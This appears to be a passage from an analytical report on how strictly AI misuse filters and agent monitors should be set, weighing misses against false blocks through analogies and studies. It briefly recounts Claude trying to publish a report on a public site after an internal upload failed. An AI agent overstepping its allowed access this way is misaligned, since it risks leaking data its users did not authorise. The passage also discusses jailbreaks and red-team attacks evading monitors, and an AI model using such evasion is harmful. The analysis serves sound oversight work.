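The best setting is between 85% and 90% recall. A better classifier would help more than any change to the threshold. With a separation of 4 and 95% recall, the monitor would stop 92% of harm, and only about 3% of use would bypass it.

In the model, people switch a check back on when it improves. But someone who turned off permission prompts months ago may never notice the change. If only half of the lost use returned in the first example, the looser setting would stop 72% of harm, barely more than the strict one. Hospital experience suggests that habits can outlast a change of settings. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016), Sowan, Gomez and colleagues tried new default settings for an intensive care unit's heart monitors, along with training for nurses, but these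 were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

A German university hospital made the opposite change in July 2016, when a software update raised its alarm threshold for low mean blood pressure from 60 millimetres of mercury to 65 or 70, depending on the method of measurement. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?* (Meidert, Hornung and colleagues, 2022) compared 4,222 patients from the three months before and after the update. The share of readings below 65 hardly changed, at 6.05% before and 5.99% after. The share of operations with at least one such reading fell from 80% to 74%, but operations with a very high share of low readings became more common. Staff could change the alarm settings themselves, which may explain why the stricter alarm achieved so little, but the study did not measure what staff did with the alarms.

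### When the riskiest users opt out

The model also assumes that bypassed use is as risky as the rest. Research on seat belts, which protect only the people who wear them, offers a correction. *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, estimates that drivers who don't wear belts are 53% more likely to crash than those who do. If belts prevent a share E of deaths among wearers, and a share u of drivers wear them, the total reduction in deaths is

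E × u × (1 + k × u²) / (1 + k),

where k is about 0.47. The formula assumes that the safest drivers start wearing belts first and that riskier ones follow as use rises.

We can apply the formula to the monitor by replacing E with recall and u with 1 − b. The estimated share of harm stopped then falls from 71% to 61% for the strict setting and from 81% to 78% for the looser one. The strict setting is now better only if its bypass share stays below about 11.5%. Evans (1987) calculates in *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use* that the correction never exceeds 5.3% for seat belts. The correction is larger here because the monitor catches 95% of the harm it examines, while belts prevent only about 41% of deaths among wearers.

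This strengthens the case for loosening only if the risky users come back, and some may not. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, drink-drivers, young men and people with earlier crashes often stay unbelted even where most drivers wear belts. Suppose that 5% of use bypasses the monitor at any setting and causes 40% of the harm. The looser setting then stops 51% of the harm (0.85 × 0.60). The strict setting stops more if the additional users it drives away cause less than about 6% of the harm. Careful programmers who lose patience with false blocks could easily cause less than that, so an operator needs to know who would return as well as how many.

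Governments raised seat belt use mainly by making belts compulsory. In the UK, use rose from 40% to over 90% when the law took effect in January 1983. US cities with such laws averaged only 50%, compared with 33% in cities without them. An employer could similarly forbid bypass mode. But a ban works badly if people can't do their job with the check in place, as with many of the bypassed machine guards in Germany.

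### Checks that users cannot switch off

The bypass model suits accidents and checks that users control. It fits badly when the provider controls the check and the harm is deliberate. Honest users who leave Claude Fable 5 because of false blocks don't make it less safe, since they were never going to misuse it. Attackers will try to get past the check at any setting, so loosening it lowers recall without bringing harmful use back under its control. Some attackers may have left for an unrestricted model, but winning them back would only give them a more capable tool.

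| Check | Who can bypass it | Likely effect of loosening it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | The programmer, by changing a setting | More people keep the prompts on |
| Machine guards | The operator, often within minutes | Fewer people defeat the guard, if it no longer prevents their work |
| Fable 5's misuse filters | Someone who finds a jailbreak | Both honest users and attackers get more help |
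| Moderation by Meta and YouTube | Authors who disguise their words | Fewer honest authors need coded language, but more harmful posts stay up |
| Automatic braking under the US rule | Almost no drivers | Fewer needless stops, but more collisions |

In *strategic classification*, people change how they appear to a classifier to get a better result. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that an institution can improve its own results against them only by becoming stricter, and that this always increases the burden on the people it judges. The paper concludes that the right setting usually lies between ignoring manipulation and guarding against it as fully as possible.

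People can also respond by leaving. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) models job applicants who apply only if their chance of passing an automated screening makes applying worthwhile. The screening therefore affects who applies, and its accuracy is measured only on those people. Similarly, if an AI company drives security researchers away, its false-block rate could fall without any improvement in its filter.

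*Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) shows how departures can also make a classifier worse. In its model, people choose whichever service will accept them, and each service learns only from its current users. Suppose fraudsters use one lender until it learns to reject them, then move to another. If the first lender retrains only on its remaining customers, it can lose its ability to recognise fraud and attract the fraudsters again. Shekhtman and Dean prove that including past users' data in retraining can stop this cycle. But their proof assumes that a perfect classifier exists, and a service has no data on honest users who never tried it.

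### Why operators loosen slowly and tighten suddenly

False blocks are frequent and quickly noticed, while misses are rare and may go unnoticed for months. The earlier chatbot gets 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. At 95% recall, its check makes about 5,000 false blocks and 5 misses a day. If the operator loosens the check to 85% recall, the bell-curve model gives about 480 false blocks and 15 misses a day. If 1% of false blocks lead to a complaint, complaints fall from about 50 a day to about 5.

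Suppose that one miss in 1,000 leads to a public incident. The average time between incidents falls from 200 days to 67, but the first month after the change still has a 64% chance of passing without one. If it does, the operator sees far fewer complaints and no harm, and may decide to loosen the filter again. An incident has an identifiable victim, whereas nobody can point to the false blocks that the looser setting avoided.

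Some of the earlier cases fit this pattern. Uber delayed emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, then removed the delay after the fatal crash. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter after a government order and loosened its filters over the following months.

Other cases don't fit this pattern. YouTube became stricter in 2020 because its reviewers couldn't work, and Meta loosened its rules in a single announced policy change. Factory workers bypass machine guards without waiting for the manufacturer to change them. Anthropic's new biology classifier cut fallbacks by about 85% with no known loss of recall, so it may actually have been more accurate. There can also be pressure to make a check stricter when false blocks are hard to see, as when users don't notice that a weaker model answered them.

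### Responses between allowing and blocking

A monitor that can only allow or block has to do one or the other in every doubtful case. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) study a classifier that can also withhold its decision, for instance by passing a case to a person. They prove that an operator who uses this option optimally is never worse off for having it, since the operator could always choose not to use it. The option can also discourage people from disguising their cases.

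In a version of their example, cases have true scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above zero deserve to pass. People can make their case look up to one point better before the effort outweighs the benefit of passing. If the operator can only accept or reject, everyone with a true score between −1 and 0 does this, and the operator wrongly accepts a quarter of all cases. If the operator instead reviews every case that appears to score between −1 and 1, none of these people can appear to score high enough to avoid review. If a review costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the operator's total cost falls by 80%.

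Some of the burden falls on honest people, because those between 0 and 1 now have to make their case look better to avoid review. Half of the cases in the example are bad, far more than in ordinary chatbot traffic. Review also takes time, so the approach is better suited to a coding agent that can work on something else in the meantime than to a chatbot whose user is waiting.

#### AgentTrust

In *AgentTrust*, independent researcher Yang (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that can allow an action, allow it with a warning, hold it for review or block it. Yang reserves blocking for clear danger. Fixed rules handle recognisably dangerous commands, such as one that deletes a computer's entire file system, and a language model judges cases the rules can't decide. When the language model only supplements the rules, its verdict counts only if its confidence is high enough.

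On 630 test actions of the kinds AgentTrust's rules were meant for, the rules alone missed 6.1% of dangerous actions. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge reduced this to 0.9%, while wrong flags on harmless actions stayed at 2.1%. On 189 less familiar actions, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8, judging them without the rules, missed 4.6% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. Wrong flags include warnings and reviews, so these are not false-block rates. AgentTrust blocked no harmless action in any test, including a simulation of 45,000 actions.

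The simulation replayed verdicts on a small set of prepared actions, so its size makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Yang's figures imply that the three test sets contain about 380 harmless actions in total. Even with none of those blocked, the actual rate of wrongly blocked actions could still be about 0.8%, twice the 0.4% Anthropic measured for Claude Code. Yang also set the confidence levels by hand, and they need adjusting for each provider's models. Nobody has tested the system on live traffic.

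AgentTrust also can't always tell harmful commands from harmless ones, because the two can be identical. In Yang's example, an engineer may read a stored password to debug a program, and an attacker may use the same command to steal it. If the monitor has no other information, it can't block the attacker without also blocking the engineer. It can hold both commands for review, and Yang counts a dangerous action held for review as caught. That assumes the reviewer will stop it, but Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the monitor wrongly flags 2.1% of harmless actions, a session with 200 of them would produce about four warnings or reviews, which could bring back some of the fatigue the design is meant to reduce.

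#### Asking about what cannot be undone

Operators can reduce the number of questions by asking only about actions that are hard to reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest.

An operator can also make more actions reversible. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes saving the current state before a destructive action so the system can restore it. In Fokou's own tests, the complete system, which also includes several layers of checks, blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no false positives. Restoring a saved state can't undo a leak, such as a password sent to an attacker. Anthropic therefore designed Claude Code's monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user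 who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

More information can prevent a false block without loosening the check. Claude Code's monitor now receives the project's version-control status before a command that could discard unsaved work, which shows whether there is any to lose. People who approve commands need similar information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

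*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* considers screening by risk the only approach that promises both few interruptions and high security, but says no product has adopted it. Claude Code's auto mode, introduced two months before the paper, comes close to it, since it asks a person only after repeated blocks or when the agent needs permission.

Letting the agent retry saves the user time, but its next attempt may be more dangerous. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Retries are safe only if the monitor checks each new attempt as carefully as the first.

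Medicine provides evidence for warnings that people can override. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. All four studies of alerts that didn't interrupt the doctor found a benefit. But in one trial, an alert that made it very hard to prescribe two interacting drugs delayed necessary treatment for some patients, and the researchers ended the trial early. Most of the 69 studies failed to meet the reviewers' quality criteria, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

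For a chatbot, partial help is often the equivalent of a warning. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study with 480 participants, found that partial help reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The chatbots tested rarely gave partial help on their own, and the models that companies use to score answers during training undervalued it.

### Measuring misses before complaints arrive

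An operator who sets a limit on misses in advance is less likely to be swayed by complaints. Suppose a company decides that its filter may miss at most 10% of harmful requests. It could test the filter on 200 harmful requests in an afternoon instead of waiting months for an incident. About 10 requests would get through at a miss rate of 5% and about 30 at 15%, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart.

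The measured loss of safety from loosening a check depends on the test. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a monitor called Jev at different thresholds. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful prompts, loosening the monitor made little difference over a wide range of thresholds, but on the harmful prompts in XSTest, it substantially raised the share that received an answer. A company that chose its test after loosening its monitor could pick AdvBench and report almost no loss of safety.

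If developers published a filter's rates of misses and false blocks from before and after a change, outsiders could see whether the filter had improved or had only traded one kind of error for the other. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic published half of this information about each of two monitors. For the biology classifier, it reported that fallbacks had become less frequent but gave no miss rate. For Claude Code's monitor, it reported that misses in tests by the safety company Apollo Research had fallen from 12% to 7%, but not whether false blocks had increased.

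The Apollo tests show a fair way to check for misses. Apollo first shared attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then used a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Because Anthropic couldn't tune the monitor to the second set, the improvement probably extends beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

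*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, says that the earlier Gemini 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests. After Google trained the Gemini 2.5 models to refuse less, people reviewed the responses that automated safety tests had flagged. They found that nearly all the apparent safety losses were false positives or not egregious. Such a review can't find harmful responses that the tests failed to flag.

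A check's overall miss rate reveals much less than its rules do, though companies may object that publishing error rates helps attackers. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, because people try to work out the rules from the decisions they see. A list of miss rates for each attack technique would be more useful to attackers, so a company could reasonably share it only with outside auditors.

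### How strict should a misuse filter be?

The best argument for a strict filter concerns deliberate, irreparable harm. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active programmes to develop biological and chemical weapons. Such an attacker won't give up because refusals are annoying, and losing an honest biologist as a user doesn't weaken the filter. If blocked requests fall back to a weaker model, the biologist still gets an answer. The company can't take back a dangerous answer, but it can loosen a strict filter once it has measured the errors.

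The best argument against a strict filter is that it can block people who are trying to prevent harm, while the attackers it stops can get help elsewhere. In the chatbot example, the strict setting catches 10 more harmful requests a day than the looser one but causes about 4,500 more false blocks. If one in 450 of those false blocks keeps someone from preventing an equally serious harm, the strict setting's safety benefit disappears. If half of the attackers could get the same help from another model, the benefit disappears at one in 900.

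A cybersecurity filter could plausibly reach that level, because defenders send many of the requests it blocks and attackers can often use other models. A filter for biological weapons is much less likely to reach it, because very few of the blocked questions would have helped anyone prevent a harm as serious as a deliberate epidemic.
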